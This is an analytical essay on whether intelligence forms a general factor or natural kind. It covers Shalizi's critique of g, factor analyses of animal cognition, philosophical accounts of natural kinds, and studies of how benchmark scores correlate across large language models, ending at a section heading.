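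If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, one factor can account for 55 percent of the variance in scores. Real results are similar or somewhat lower. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, say that one factor accounts for about half of the variance in people's performance, while Shalizi puts the typical figure at around a third.

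You can't tell whether one of these percentages is impressive without knowing how many tests went into it. Under the formula, ten uncorrelated tests still give 10 percent, and three give 33 percent.

### What Shalizi's criticism refutes

Shalizi thinks psychologists have read far too much into the general factor. If a set of measurements all correlate positively, the Frobenius–Perron theorem guarantees that one factor will account for more of the variance than any other and will correlate positively with every measurement. Anyone who finds such a set of correlations, called a positive manifold, will therefore also find a general factor, so finding the factor is no extra evidence of anything.

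A meaningless factor can also account for much of the variance in test scores. Shalizi had a computer choose random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and repeated this a thousand times. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 percent of the variance.

Shalizi uses a model that Godfrey Thomson devised in the 1910s to argue against some psychologists' view that strong correlations must have a common cause. Shalizi simulated 1,000 people, each with 2,766 abilities that were independent of one another. Each of 11 tests drew on several hundred of these abilities. The tests shared some abilities, but only three contributed to all 11. One factor still accounted for 48 percent of the variance in the scores, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that a second factor was needed. The 48 percent was higher than usual, as the average over a thousand repeats was 29 percent.

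These simulations show that we can't infer from a positive manifold that a single general ability produces it, but they don't rule out such an ability. Shalizi compares the inference to reading the time from a watch that has stopped at 12, which is no evidence of the time even if it happens to be 12 o'clock.

Alexander's argument depends only on the correlations, and the simulations don't cast doubt on them. Shalizi agrees that people's scores on almost any set of mental tests will correlate positively. Thomson's imaginary people have no general ability, but someone who does well on one test will probably do well on the next, so a word like "bright" would still be useful to them. The cause of the correlations in real people still matters because it affects whether the same correlations would appear in something built quite differently.

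Shalizi challenges Alexander more seriously when he says that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates well with the existing ones. In one of his random examples, a single factor accounted for 56 percent of the variance. When he dropped the test that fit worst, the figure rose to 68 percent. If psychologists have been doing this for a century, they have partly created the positive manifold themselves. The blogger Dalliard disputes this in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, which accuses Shalizi of misstating key facts and leaving out the best evidence for g. Shalizi's own concession about "pretty much any" set of tests is also hard to reconcile with the idea that careful selection produces most of the correlation. But Shalizi may still be right that the tests miss some abilities. He cites friends of the economist Tyler Cowen in San Agustin Oapan, a Mexican village, who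 do things that plainly take intelligence but who Cowen thinks would score badly on IQ tests.

Shalizi also jokes that one could combine IQ tests, fitness tests and ratings of people's looks into a single score. These all correlate positively, more or less, so they would also yield a general factor, which he proposes to name after *arete*, the Greek word for excellence. The example shows that positive correlations alone don't make a concept useful, and that their strength matters too.

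### Differences among individual animals

In animals, the correlations are mostly weak. Researchers look for a general factor by giving several tasks to many individuals of one species, just as psychologists give several tests to many people. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found signs of one in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Burkart and colleagues (2017) reviewed such research and judged the results for rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence. Arden and Zietsch (2017) replied with a paper whose title makes roughly the same point as Shalizi, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

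Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, collected 555 correlations between animals' performances on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185. At that correlation, an animal that beats another at one task will also beat it at a second about 56 percent of the time, slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

This is consistent with studies in which a general factor accounts for about a third of the variance in animals' performance. The formula gives a share of 35 percent for five tasks that all correlate at 0.185, and it would give 20 percent even if the tasks were unrelated.

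A study of pied babblers, a southern African bird, shows how the first component can account for a large share of the variance when there are only a few tasks. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports on 38 birds that learned an association, learned its reverse, and did a task that required self-control. The first component accounted for 59.5 percent of the variance. But the correlations between tasks were 0.65, 0.29 and 0.14, and only the highest was statistically significant. It was between learning an association and learning its reverse, which are hardly separate abilities. The three correlations average 0.36, for which the formula gives a share of 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for three uncorrelated tasks.

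The choice of tasks can also determine whether a general factor appears. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, researchers gave nine tasks to 31 pheasants and analyzed every possible set of six. Only 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant single factor. A researcher who used only six tasks could therefore have reported either that pheasants have general intelligence or that they don't, depending on which six they chose. Weak correlations are common in other work too. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* mentions three earlier studies with 15 pairs of tasks each, and the correlation was below 0.25 in 26 of those 45 pairs.

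Poor measurement might explain some of these low correlations. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that nobody knows whether they mean that the abilities are separate or only that the tasks measure them imprecisely. An animal may fail a task because it is nervous or isn't hungry that day. Suppose animals' first and second attempts at the same task correlate at only 0.4. Then two abilities with a true correlation of 0.46 would appear to correlate at only about 0.185. So the abilities of individual animals may be more strongly correlated than the data suggest, but at present the data only weakly support Alexander.

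### Differences between species

Alexander relies more on comparisons between species. He says humans are smarter than chimps in many ways, chimps smarter than cows, and cows smarter than frogs. This claim is separate from the one about individuals. Some researchers write g for a general factor among individuals and G for one among species.

Abilities can be correlated across species without being correlated within them, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine two species in which skill at finding food and skill at using tools are uncorrelated among members of the same species. If the average member of one species is four standard deviations better at both, and you test equal numbers of each together, the correlation will be 0.8. The Taiwanese factory workers are a mild example of the same effect. The men and women differed in several types of hand strength, and the researchers put them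 in one group, which tends to raise the correlations. Conversely, two skills could be closely correlated within every species while one species excelled at the first and another at the second.

Alexander's main example of a difference between species is that humans do better than chimps, cows and fish on both parts of the SAT. These animals can't take the SAT, so they would all fail both parts equally. The example shows only that people do better than animals on tests made for people, and doesn't show how the animals' abilities compare with one another.

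Animals' results on tasks they can do fit a single general factor less well. *A Modular Mind* describes an experiment in which Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques and olive baboons a series of tasks about the physical world and about other individuals. The differences between the two species varied with the type of task, and a general factor could not account for them. The paper also describes work by Herrmann and colleagues on individual chimpanzees, in which one factor was not enough to explain the variation in performance.

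Some scientists doubt that anyone can rank species by intelligence. The psychologist Euan Macphail claimed that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* endorses the criticism that, without an agreed definition that provides a scale, nobody can say whether such differences exist. The article recommends comparing species on specific capacities that researchers can define and measure. The same criticism applies equally to Alexander's ranking of chimps, cows and frogs.

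Alexander allows for some exceptions, such as chimps being better than humans at a few things and birds navigating very well by instinct because they are specialized for it. These exceptions are reasonable, but if we call an animal specialized whenever it beats a supposedly smarter one, nothing we observe could count against the ranking of species by intelligence. To avoid this, researchers would have to say in advance which tasks call for a specialized skill.

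The ranking is most doubtful where the gaps are small or the results are mixed. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens perform about as well as apes, although their brains are tiny by comparison. The ravens did best on tasks about quantities and worst on spatial ones. Asking whether a raven is smarter than a chimp is therefore rather like asking whether Tyson is stronger than Schwarzenegger. Humans are so far ahead of other animals at planning, calculating and making tools that comparing a human with a chimp is more like comparing Tyson with the grandmother. Bostrom's example of people and gorillas relies on a gap of this size, so it doesn't require us to rank the other species.

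## Whether intelligence is a natural kind

People's mental abilities are correlated, but a correlation found in one group may not hold in another. Knowing what produces the correlation would help us judge where it holds. Philosophers approach this by asking whether intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful. Uranium and chimpanzees are standard examples. Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* contrasts them with "things about the size of a toaster". If one lump of uranium is radioactive, you can expect the next to be radioactive too, but you can't infer anything about other toaster-sized objects from finding one that is radioactive.

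### Why philosophers gave up essences

On the traditional view, every natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have and that explains their other properties. Gold fits this view well because every gold atom has 79 protons, and that number largely explains how gold behaves. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) says that essences would explain why certain properties "clump" together, and so why we can infer some of them from others.

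Species do not seem to have essences. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* argues that no internal feature of an organism, in its genes or its body, can define its species, because other members may lack that feature or evolve a different one. A zoologist can still identify a tiger from its DNA, but the DNA is only evidence of the species, as a rash is evidence of measles.

Many diseases also lack a sharp boundary. Serpico and Guala point out in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (2025) that traits typical of autism and psychosis appear in mild forms throughout the population. In 2013 American psychiatrists merged several types of autism into a single spectrum. Body mass index varies continuously, so doctors have to choose where unhealthy values begin.

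Yet "tiger" and "autism" are much more informative than "toaster-sized". Philosophers wanted an account of natural kinds that explained this without requiring essences.

### Boyd's homeostatic clusters

Richard Boyd supplied the most influential account of natural kinds, the homeostatic property cluster. The name comes from homeostasis, the physiological term for how a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. On Boyd's account, certain properties must often occur together, although a member of the kind may lack some of them. They must occur together because some of the properties favor the presence of the others, because an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both.

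Diseases illustrate Boyd's account. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson (2026) argues that the disordered process in a patient's body is a mechanism that explains why a disease's symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to go together. Boyd's account requires such a mechanism, while a correlational cluster requires only that the properties tend to go together.

Boyd said little about what counts as a mechanism. According to Onishi and Serpico's *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021), he allowed a mechanism to be one cause or several, inside the thing or outside it. Carl Craver objected in 2009 that our interests then help determine which kinds there are. For example, if psychiatrists found two mechanisms behind schizophrenia, Boyd's followers would divide it into two disorders. But the number of mechanisms depends on which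 factors we count as parts of a mechanism and how much detail we include.

Causes and clusters may also not match one to one. People catch HIV in several ways that all lead to the same infection, while late-stage syphilis can take quite different forms in different patients. Someone trying to prevent HIV has reason to sort cases by how people caught it, but a doctor treating the infection may not.

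Slater would drop the requirement for a mechanism. He argues that having one isn't enough, because a thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism but won't keep a room warm if the wiring is unreliable. He also argues that a mechanism isn't necessary, because every up quark has the same spin and charge, and this may simply be a basic law with no underlying mechanism. Magnus makes a similar objection in *NK≠HPC*, using the mass of the electron. Slater concludes that prediction requires only a stable cluster of properties, whatever makes it stable.

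Onishi and Serpico reply that this account is too thin to explain some inferences scientists make that depend on considering the underlying process. An example that Slater borrows from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke shows why the process can matter. Suppose a roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row, and you have watched the first fifty spins. The next spin will in fact be red, but if you know that the wheel is unbiased, you have no good reason to expect it. Slater can answer that such a run isn't stable in his sense, but you know that only because you know how roulette wheels work.

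Onishi and Serpico also consider Muhammad Ali Khalidi's proposal to replace mechanisms with networks of causes, and find that Craver's objection still applies. For example, gold has many of its properties only at certain temperatures. Someone drawing a diagram of the causes could treat temperature as part of what makes something gold or as a background condition, and the choice affects which kinds the diagram shows. They conclude that any satisfactory account of natural kinds must mention human interests.

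### What might hold mental abilities together

Psychologists have proposed several explanations of the positive manifold, and they differ in whether they meet Boyd's conditions.

Spearman thought g was a form of mental energy. Arthur Jensen and other later psychologists who believed in a common cause looked for its basis in the brain. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, lists working memory, processing speed, neural efficiency and brain size among the candidates. If one of these raised or lowered every mental ability, it would be an underlying mechanism of the sort Boyd described. Intelligence would then be a homeostatic cluster, and g would measure something real in the brain.

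Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed instead that abilities reinforce one another as children develop. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of a science lesson, for instance, and learns new words in it. In the simplest version of their model, each ability grows until it reaches this level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (the sum of the other abilities)

Here Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help, and M is the strength of the help it gets from each of the others. Suppose there are ten abilities, the ten values of K are independent of one another with a variance of 1, and M is 0.075. If you add up the ten equations, the sum of the abilities comes to T/(1 − 9M), where T is the sum of the ten values of K. Putting this back into the equation for a single ability gives:

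(1 + M)xᵢ = Kᵢ + cT, where c = M/(1 − 9M), or about 0.23

Every ability now depends partly on T, so the abilities are correlated even though the values of K are not. The right-hand sides for two different abilities have a covariance of 2c + 10c², or about 0.99, and each has a variance of about 1.99, so the correlation is 0.5. One factor would account for 55 percent of the variance in these children's scores. But no general ability produced the scores, so g would only summarize them.

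Intelligence would still be a homeostatic cluster in this model, because having some of the abilities makes having the others more likely. So intelligence could be a natural kind even if g is only a statistical summary. People who argue about whether g is real often overlook this possibility.

Another explanation is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. In Godfrey Thomson's model, tests share many small, independent abilities. Kovacs and Conway (2016) developed a more realistic version. They propose that many different tests require the same executive processes, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to words or shapes. Someone with weak executive processes will do badly on many tests, however good their other abilities are.

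On this explanation too, g is only a summary. In Thomson's account the test scores correlate but the small abilities behind them don't, so it is hard to see those abilities as a homeostatic cluster. One could call the whole collection of shared abilities a single mechanism, but Craver thinks that kind of choice depends on our interests. If Kovacs and Conway are right, the executive processes look more like a natural kind than intelligence does.

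The explanations also imply different effects of improving one ability. If a common cause produces the correlations, teaching a child more words needn't help with anything else. In the mutual reinforcement example, raising one value of K by 1 point would eventually raise that ability by about 1.15 points and each of the other nine by about 0.21. If the tests share processes, only tasks that use the improved process would benefit. Researchers therefore have ways to tell the explanations apart, though not from a single set of correlations, and more than one may be partly true.

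### Serpico's case against a natural kind

Serpico criticizes the view, which he finds in both mental testing and behavioral genetics, that intelligence is a highly heritable general ability that varies by degree, like height. He doubts that this view describes a real division in nature.

One difficulty is that a single quantity isn't a cluster of properties. Low mood varies by degree, and psychiatrists treat it as one sign of depression. Serpico says it makes sense to ask whether depression is a natural kind, but not whether low mood is. If intelligence is only a quantity, it is more like low mood than depression.

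Serpico also accuses researchers of "folk essentialism", the everyday belief that living things have a fixed inner nature that explains their traits, when they interpret the heritability of IQ. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is due to genetic differences, and geneticists generally put it at 50 to 80 percent for IQ. A figure of 80 percent does not mean that genes supply four fifths of anyone's intelligence. Serpico imagines a population in which the only one-armed people lost an arm in a war. The heritability of having two arms would be zero there, although genes play a large part in growing arms.

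Dividing the causes of intelligence into 80 percent genes and 20 percent environment also assumes that the two act separately, whereas developmental biologists find that they interact. People with the genetic condition phenylketonuria, for example, can't properly process a substance found in many foods, and it harms their developing brains unless they follow a special diet. These are good objections to careless claims about genes, but they have little bearing on whether people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

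Serpico finds Boyd's account more promising than the idea of a single inherited quantity. Of two people with an IQ of 65, one may be weak at mathematics and the other at language, or one may have had a head injury and the other very little schooling. No single mental process is necessary for reaching a particular score, so a cluster fits the facts better than an essence. In his model, the cluster's properties include performance on the parts of an IQ test, the mental processes behind that performance and perhaps some genes. The IQ score represents the cluster, g is the mechanism that holds it together, and intelligence is the kind, to which all humans belong.

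The model works only if g is a mechanism, and Serpico points out that psychologists can't establish this from test scores alone. If it isn't, he says, IQ represents "a mere set of properties", and general intelligence is not a natural kind. He suggests studying specific processes instead, some of which may turn out to be kinds. Animals differ measurably in how fast they escape from predators, but he thinks it would be odd to look for genes for escape speed rather than for the traits that affect it. He also quotes a 2014 article in which van der Maas and two colleagues compare intelligence with health, which has no genes of its own and no location in the body. He concludes that we don't need to regard intelligence as a kind in any sense.

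Serpico is right that the evidence doesn't oblige us to treat intelligence as a natural kind. But he moves too quickly from the claim that g is not a mechanism to the claim that nothing holds the abilities together. He notes that Boyd allowed a mechanism to involve several phenomena, and mutual reinforcement among the abilities would be enough.

His examples also don't weaken Scott Alexander's position. "Cheetahs are faster than tortoises" is true and lets us predict which would win a race, and doctors can say that one patient is healthier than another. If intelligence resembles speed or health, we can truthfully say who has more of it even if it isn't a natural kind.

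### Intelligent behavior and cognition

Some philosophers define the category in other ways. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, does it entirely by what a system does. He noticed that researchers who disagree about the definition of intelligence tend to mention the same few features. He therefore calls a system intelligent if its behavior is, often enough:

- general, or appropriate in many different circumstances;
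- flexible, so that it changes suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, so that it changes suitably in light of past experience.

Coelho Mollo offers this as a working description and doesn't claim that intelligence is a natural kind. He wants it to apply equally to people, other animals and machines, whatever goes on inside them. The description excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue played excellent chess but could do nothing else.

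This is a sensible way to decide what to study. It is less helpful for prediction, because quite different mechanisms could produce the same four features, and systems that share them may have little else in common. Coelho Mollo also says that the four features can partly be defined in terms of one another. Finding them together would then be weak evidence of a correlational cluster, like a correlation between two tests of mental arithmetic, which measure the same skill.

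Buckner is more ambitious. He argues that cognition, which he distinguishes from reflexes and simple learned associations, is a homeostatic cluster. He takes its properties from the tests that psychologists use on animals, and finds eight:

- responding to the same signal differently in different contexts;
- solving new problems quickly;
- sorting things into classes by more than their appearance;
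- learning abstract relations such as "same" and "different";
- combining information from several senses;
- dropping a habit when it stops working;
- putting things in order, for example by size or rank;
- forming expectations and noticing when events violate them.

Researchers tested the first of these by playing recordings of alarm calls to vervet monkeys. When the monkeys heard the call that warns of an eagle, those in the treetops ran down, while those in bushes hid deeper. An automatic response would have been the same in both places. No property on Buckner's list is necessary, and one or two alone are not enough. For instance, animals quickly learn to avoid a food that made them sick, but this type of learning is otherwise inflexible.

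Buckner admits that there is little direct evidence that the eight properties occur together, because most research groups specialize in one or two of the tests. He relies on a 2008 review by Lefebvre and Sol, which found that tool use, innovation, imitation, speed of learning and the ability to reverse a learned choice are correlated across a variety of birds and mammals. He adds that negative correlations seem to be rare, although we would expect them if unrelated abilities were competing for the brain's resources. This evidence is encouraging, but much of it compares species. Poirier and colleagues found that the correlations are mostly weak among individuals of the same species.

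Buckner has two candidates for the mechanism. One is a group of brain structures that includes the hippocampus. Damage to them impairs many of the abilities on his list, but the size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5 percent of the variation in cognitive flexibility. The other is a pattern of connections that many networks across the brain might share.

He compares cognition with metal to show how such different abilities could belong to one kind. Gold, nickel and lithium are different elements, but their outer electrons are arranged in similar ways, which explains why they all conduct electricity and tend to be shiny. Mercury is an exception because it is liquid at room temperature, and chemists can explain that too. Octopuses and bees might be exceptions of this sort, since their brains have structures that researchers compare to those in mammalian brains.

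The comparison shows that a broad and varied category can be a natural kind, but not that cognition is one. Chemists have found the mechanism in metals, while Buckner is still choosing between candidate mechanisms for cognition. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, Halina also questions the contrast he starts from. She argues that innate tendencies and associative learning support flexible behavior in complex ways, so we shouldn't divide organisms into intelligent ones and merely mechanical ones.

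### Prediction without a natural kind

Serpico and Guala, citing Slater, say that statistical correlations are enough for inductive inference. This is plainly true when the new cases are like those already observed. A college can use applicants' verbal scores to predict their math scores without knowing why the two are correlated, and the prediction will be just as good whether the cause is brain size, mutual reinforcement or shared processes. So a correlational cluster that is not a natural kind can support prediction.

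The difficulty comes with new kinds of cases. Serpico and Guala describe data on public debt and economic growth from 1946 to 2009, in which countries with more debt tended to grow more slowly. They warn that because nations may develop over centuries, a correlation from a few decades could be an unreliable guide. A correlation among people's abilities could be just as unreliable for an octopus or a machine. To rely on it there, we need some reason to think that whatever produces the correlation in people is also present in the octopus or machine.

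Showing that human intelligence is a natural kind wouldn't provide that reason. Whatever holds human abilities together may work only in brains that develop as ours do, just as Slater's thermostat works only when it has power. But if we knew the mechanism, we would know what to look for in a machine. If human abilities go together because they reinforce one another during learning, we should ask whether a machine's skills also help one another as it learns, or whether engineers built in each skill separately. If they go together because different tasks use the same processes, we should ask whether that is also true of the machine. Kasparov's skill at chess made it likely that he would score well on an IQ test, but Deep Blue beat him by searching through enormous numbers of positions, a method that doesn't help with reading a newspaper.

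## Whether the abilities of AI systems form a cluster

Nearly everyone can see, remember, talk and plan, because human brains have much the same design. Engineers can leave any of these abilities out of a machine, so some of Scott Alexander's critics doubt that his argument about people carries over to AI. If human abilities go together because human brains share a design, we have no reason to expect the same of AI systems, whose architectures can differ completely. That would explain why nobody can say whether a language model is smarter than a self-driving car.

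These critics also think that the SAT makes the question look too easy, because its verbal and math parts are both written tests. A football test could instead have a written part about the rules and a physical part on the field. People's scores on the two parts would probably correlate, since people who play tend to learn the rules. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, would have done very well on the written part but couldn't have taken the physical part.

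Defenders can reply that computation and training data underlie the various abilities of AI systems, as g is supposed to underlie those of people. For decades researchers tried to improve AI by building in human knowledge about each task, but general methods with more computing power repeatedly worked better. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research, and Alexander borrowed the phrase for his title. Training a language model on more text with more computation usually improves its grammar, arithmetic and programming together, although nobody designed a separate part for each.

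As the critics argue, the defenders' third claim, that abilities go together in AI systems, is false if it covers every machine that people call AI. More computation would have made Deep Blue better at chess but at nothing else. The claim could still be true of large language models, which developers are trying to make good at everything. Researchers have now tested it on thousands of these models.

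### How closely benchmark scores correlate

Researchers test the claim by giving each model a series of benchmarks, as they would give a person a series of mental tests. A benchmark is a standard set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

For an early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac took models' scores on 12 tests from a public website. The tests covered school arithmetic, everyday reasoning, reading and knowledge of particular subjects. The website listed 3,862 models, but many were near copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed those that were too similar, which left 591. A general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in the remaining models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

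Later results are higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) reported 79.4 percent for a recent group of leading models. If a dozen benchmarks are all equally correlated, that share implies a correlation of about 0.78 between each pair, slightly above the 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT. With random scores, the first component would account for more than 15 percent of the variance only one time in 20.

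These correlations would be weak evidence of a cluster if the benchmarks all tested the same skill. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, checked for this by sorting 17 benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a math benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

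Because the scores agree so well, Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into a single number for each of about 200 models, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so a simple average wouldn't be fair. The index instead gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

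Here a is a positive number that determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, a much weaker model close to 0 and a much stronger one close to 100. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number is an oversimplification, but the numbers fit models' actual scores well.

So the abilities that benchmarks measure form a correlational cluster among language models, and a tighter one than among people. What we can infer from this about other abilities or future models depends on why the scores correlate.

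### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Testing two species together can make abilities look correlated even if they aren't correlated within either species. Language models have improved so fast that testing old and new ones together could have the same effect. Epoch AI itself warns about this. One of its benchmarks has results for models released between 2019 and 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

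*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measured how closely models' benchmark scores track their release dates. For 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. Release date alone accounted for between 47 percent of the variance (on GSM8K, a set of school math problems) and 72 percent (on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). If those two benchmarks had nothing in common except that newer models do better, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

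Krakauer then subtracted from each score the value expected given the model's release date. The remainders show how good a model was for its time. They still had an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of their variance. A model that was unusually good at math for its time was usually also good at programming for its time. Release dates therefore inflate the general factor, but most of it remains after their effect is removed.

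### Is the general factor just size?

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Bigger models generally do better, so the general factor might only reflect size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how 4,395 publicly downloadable models did on 19 types of problem, such as detecting sarcasm, spotting logical fallacies and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between problem types was 0.64. When Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size and correlated the remainders, the average fell to 0.48.

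Even among models of the same size, these abilities have a correlation of 0.48, about as high as the correlation between people's abilities. Ilić and Gignac put the average for people's mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

Kearns is more sceptical. In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the problem types shared. Kearns calls this factor illusory and considers it a proxy for model size, because it split into several smaller factors in an analysis that took size into account. But that analysis also rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve. When Kearns rescaled them without taking size into account, the large factor split in almost the same way, into factors of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the rescaling seems to have caused the split. Size also explained less than half of the variation in models' scores on the original factor.

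In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used results from the same public leaderboard but came to a different view of the general factor. They compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models and preferred one with a strong general factor plus a smaller factor for each of six benchmarks. The general factor rose steadily with model size. Most of the smaller factors had little to do with size, and skill at following instructions depended mainly on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training. Some of the tuning that improved instruction-following was associated with worse results on a test of informal reasoning.

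Hardy and colleagues also note that many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few original models. So 4,000 entries provide much less evidence than 4,000 people would, and the correlations could partly reflect the strengths of a few model families.

Even if Kearns is right about size, the defenders' case is only slightly weaker. They had suggested that computation might play the role in machines that g is supposed to play in people, and larger models generally take more computation to train. Size would then be a common cause of the correlations, as some psychologists think brain size or processing speed is in humans. Someone who sees that one model writes better than another could still infer that it probably programs better, even without knowing that it is larger.

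### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

In late 2024 developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks the general factor was already weakening by then, as developers started to specialize, and that reasoning models weakened it further. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onward.

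The last of these figures provides almost no evidence of a decline. If four models take four unrelated tests, the first component will account for about 60 percent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models often correlate by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

The earlier decline is more credible but still doubtful. Krakauer repeated the comparison with five benchmarks and seven models in each of the first two periods, and the share fell from 92 to 77 percent. By the formula, the average correlation fell from 0.90 to about 0.71, a difference that could easily arise by chance with seven models. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the decline because each period is so short. But the first period lasted 13 months, and scores on one benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year. Release dates would therefore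 have raised the correlations more in the first period than in the second, which lasted six months.

Krakauer also reports trade-offs between abilities. With the general factor removed, most of the correlations among the five benchmarks became negative, and the average was −0.24. This is largely due to arithmetic. The general factor gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its expected level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, even if no ability comes at another's expense.

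Within those leftovers, competition math and graduate science questions still had a positive correlation of 0.59, and school math and programming had one of 0.53. That suggests a modest division between difficult reasoning and routine problem-solving. But *One Capability or Many?* found a first component that explained 79.4 percent of the variance, well over a year after reasoning models had become common. It used different benchmarks, so the figure can't show whether the factor has become weaker or stronger, only that it hasn't collapsed.

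### What factor analysis leaves out

A factor analysis can detect an ability only if the systems being tested differ in it. None of Ilić and Gignac's 591 models could drive a car, so if the study had included a driving test, every model would have scored zero and the general factor would have been the same. Adding a test on which every model got full marks wouldn't have changed it either.

The ADeLe Team, who developed a rival method of evaluating AI, argue that factor analysis is unreliable for machines because the population of AI models changes every few months, whereas human abilities have a stable structure. Psychologists also spent decades assembling a varied collection of tests, while AI researchers use whatever benchmarks are popular. The team point to conflicting results: Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, Ilić found one, and Epoch AI found two.

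The ADeLe Team instead define 18 capabilities in advance, including reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. They rate how much of each capability a problem demands, then estimate the level of demand at which a given model starts to fail. They used these profiles to predict how 15 models would do on unfamiliar tasks. Given one problem that a model solved and one that it failed, the method assigned the solved problem a higher chance of success 73 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model.

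This is good evidence that a single number leaves out useful information about which problems a model can solve. It is consistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are uneven, although the team say it is not. If every model were excellent at chemistry and poor at reading clocks, and better models were slightly better at both, one factor would describe the differences between the models perfectly, even though each model would have a very uneven profile.

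Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people to look for abilities that the usual benchmarks miss. One was Raven's matrices, in which you work out the rule behind a grid of patterns and supply the missing one. When ten models took it with pictures, their scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, which is too wide a range to tell whether this ability belongs to the cluster. The models' overall results on the three psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average, so most of what the new tests measured belonged to the cluster.

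### Putting people on the same scale

The single scale works much less well when it includes people. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave versions of their tests to people, and found that people and models have trouble with different things. People averaged 81 percent on Raven's matrices with pictures, but about 44 percent on a version made of letters and symbols. The models generally did better with text than with pictures.

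Another test involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. People mostly went wrong by forgetting which boxes they had opened, and became nearly perfect when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest of the versions that used pictures. On one version, the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

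The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can't represent such differences. Because a is positive, a person or model with a higher C must have a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. Whichever group gets the higher C, the formula wrongly predicts that this group will do better on both.

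In August 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four dimensions and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The dimensions correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models scored higher than every human group on scientific knowledge but lower than human experts on abstract puzzles.

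This doesn't show that AI has exactly four abilities. The researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Without any such assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of dimensions from the same data. But the case against a single scale requires only two benchmarks on which people and models rank in opposite orders, whatever the number of abilities.

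We can therefore use a correlation among models to predict how one model will compare with another, but not how a model will compare with a person. A new model that beats its predecessor at math will probably beat it at programming too. But a model that beats every mathematician may still be worse than a child at some visual puzzle.

### One ability, or many that developers improve together

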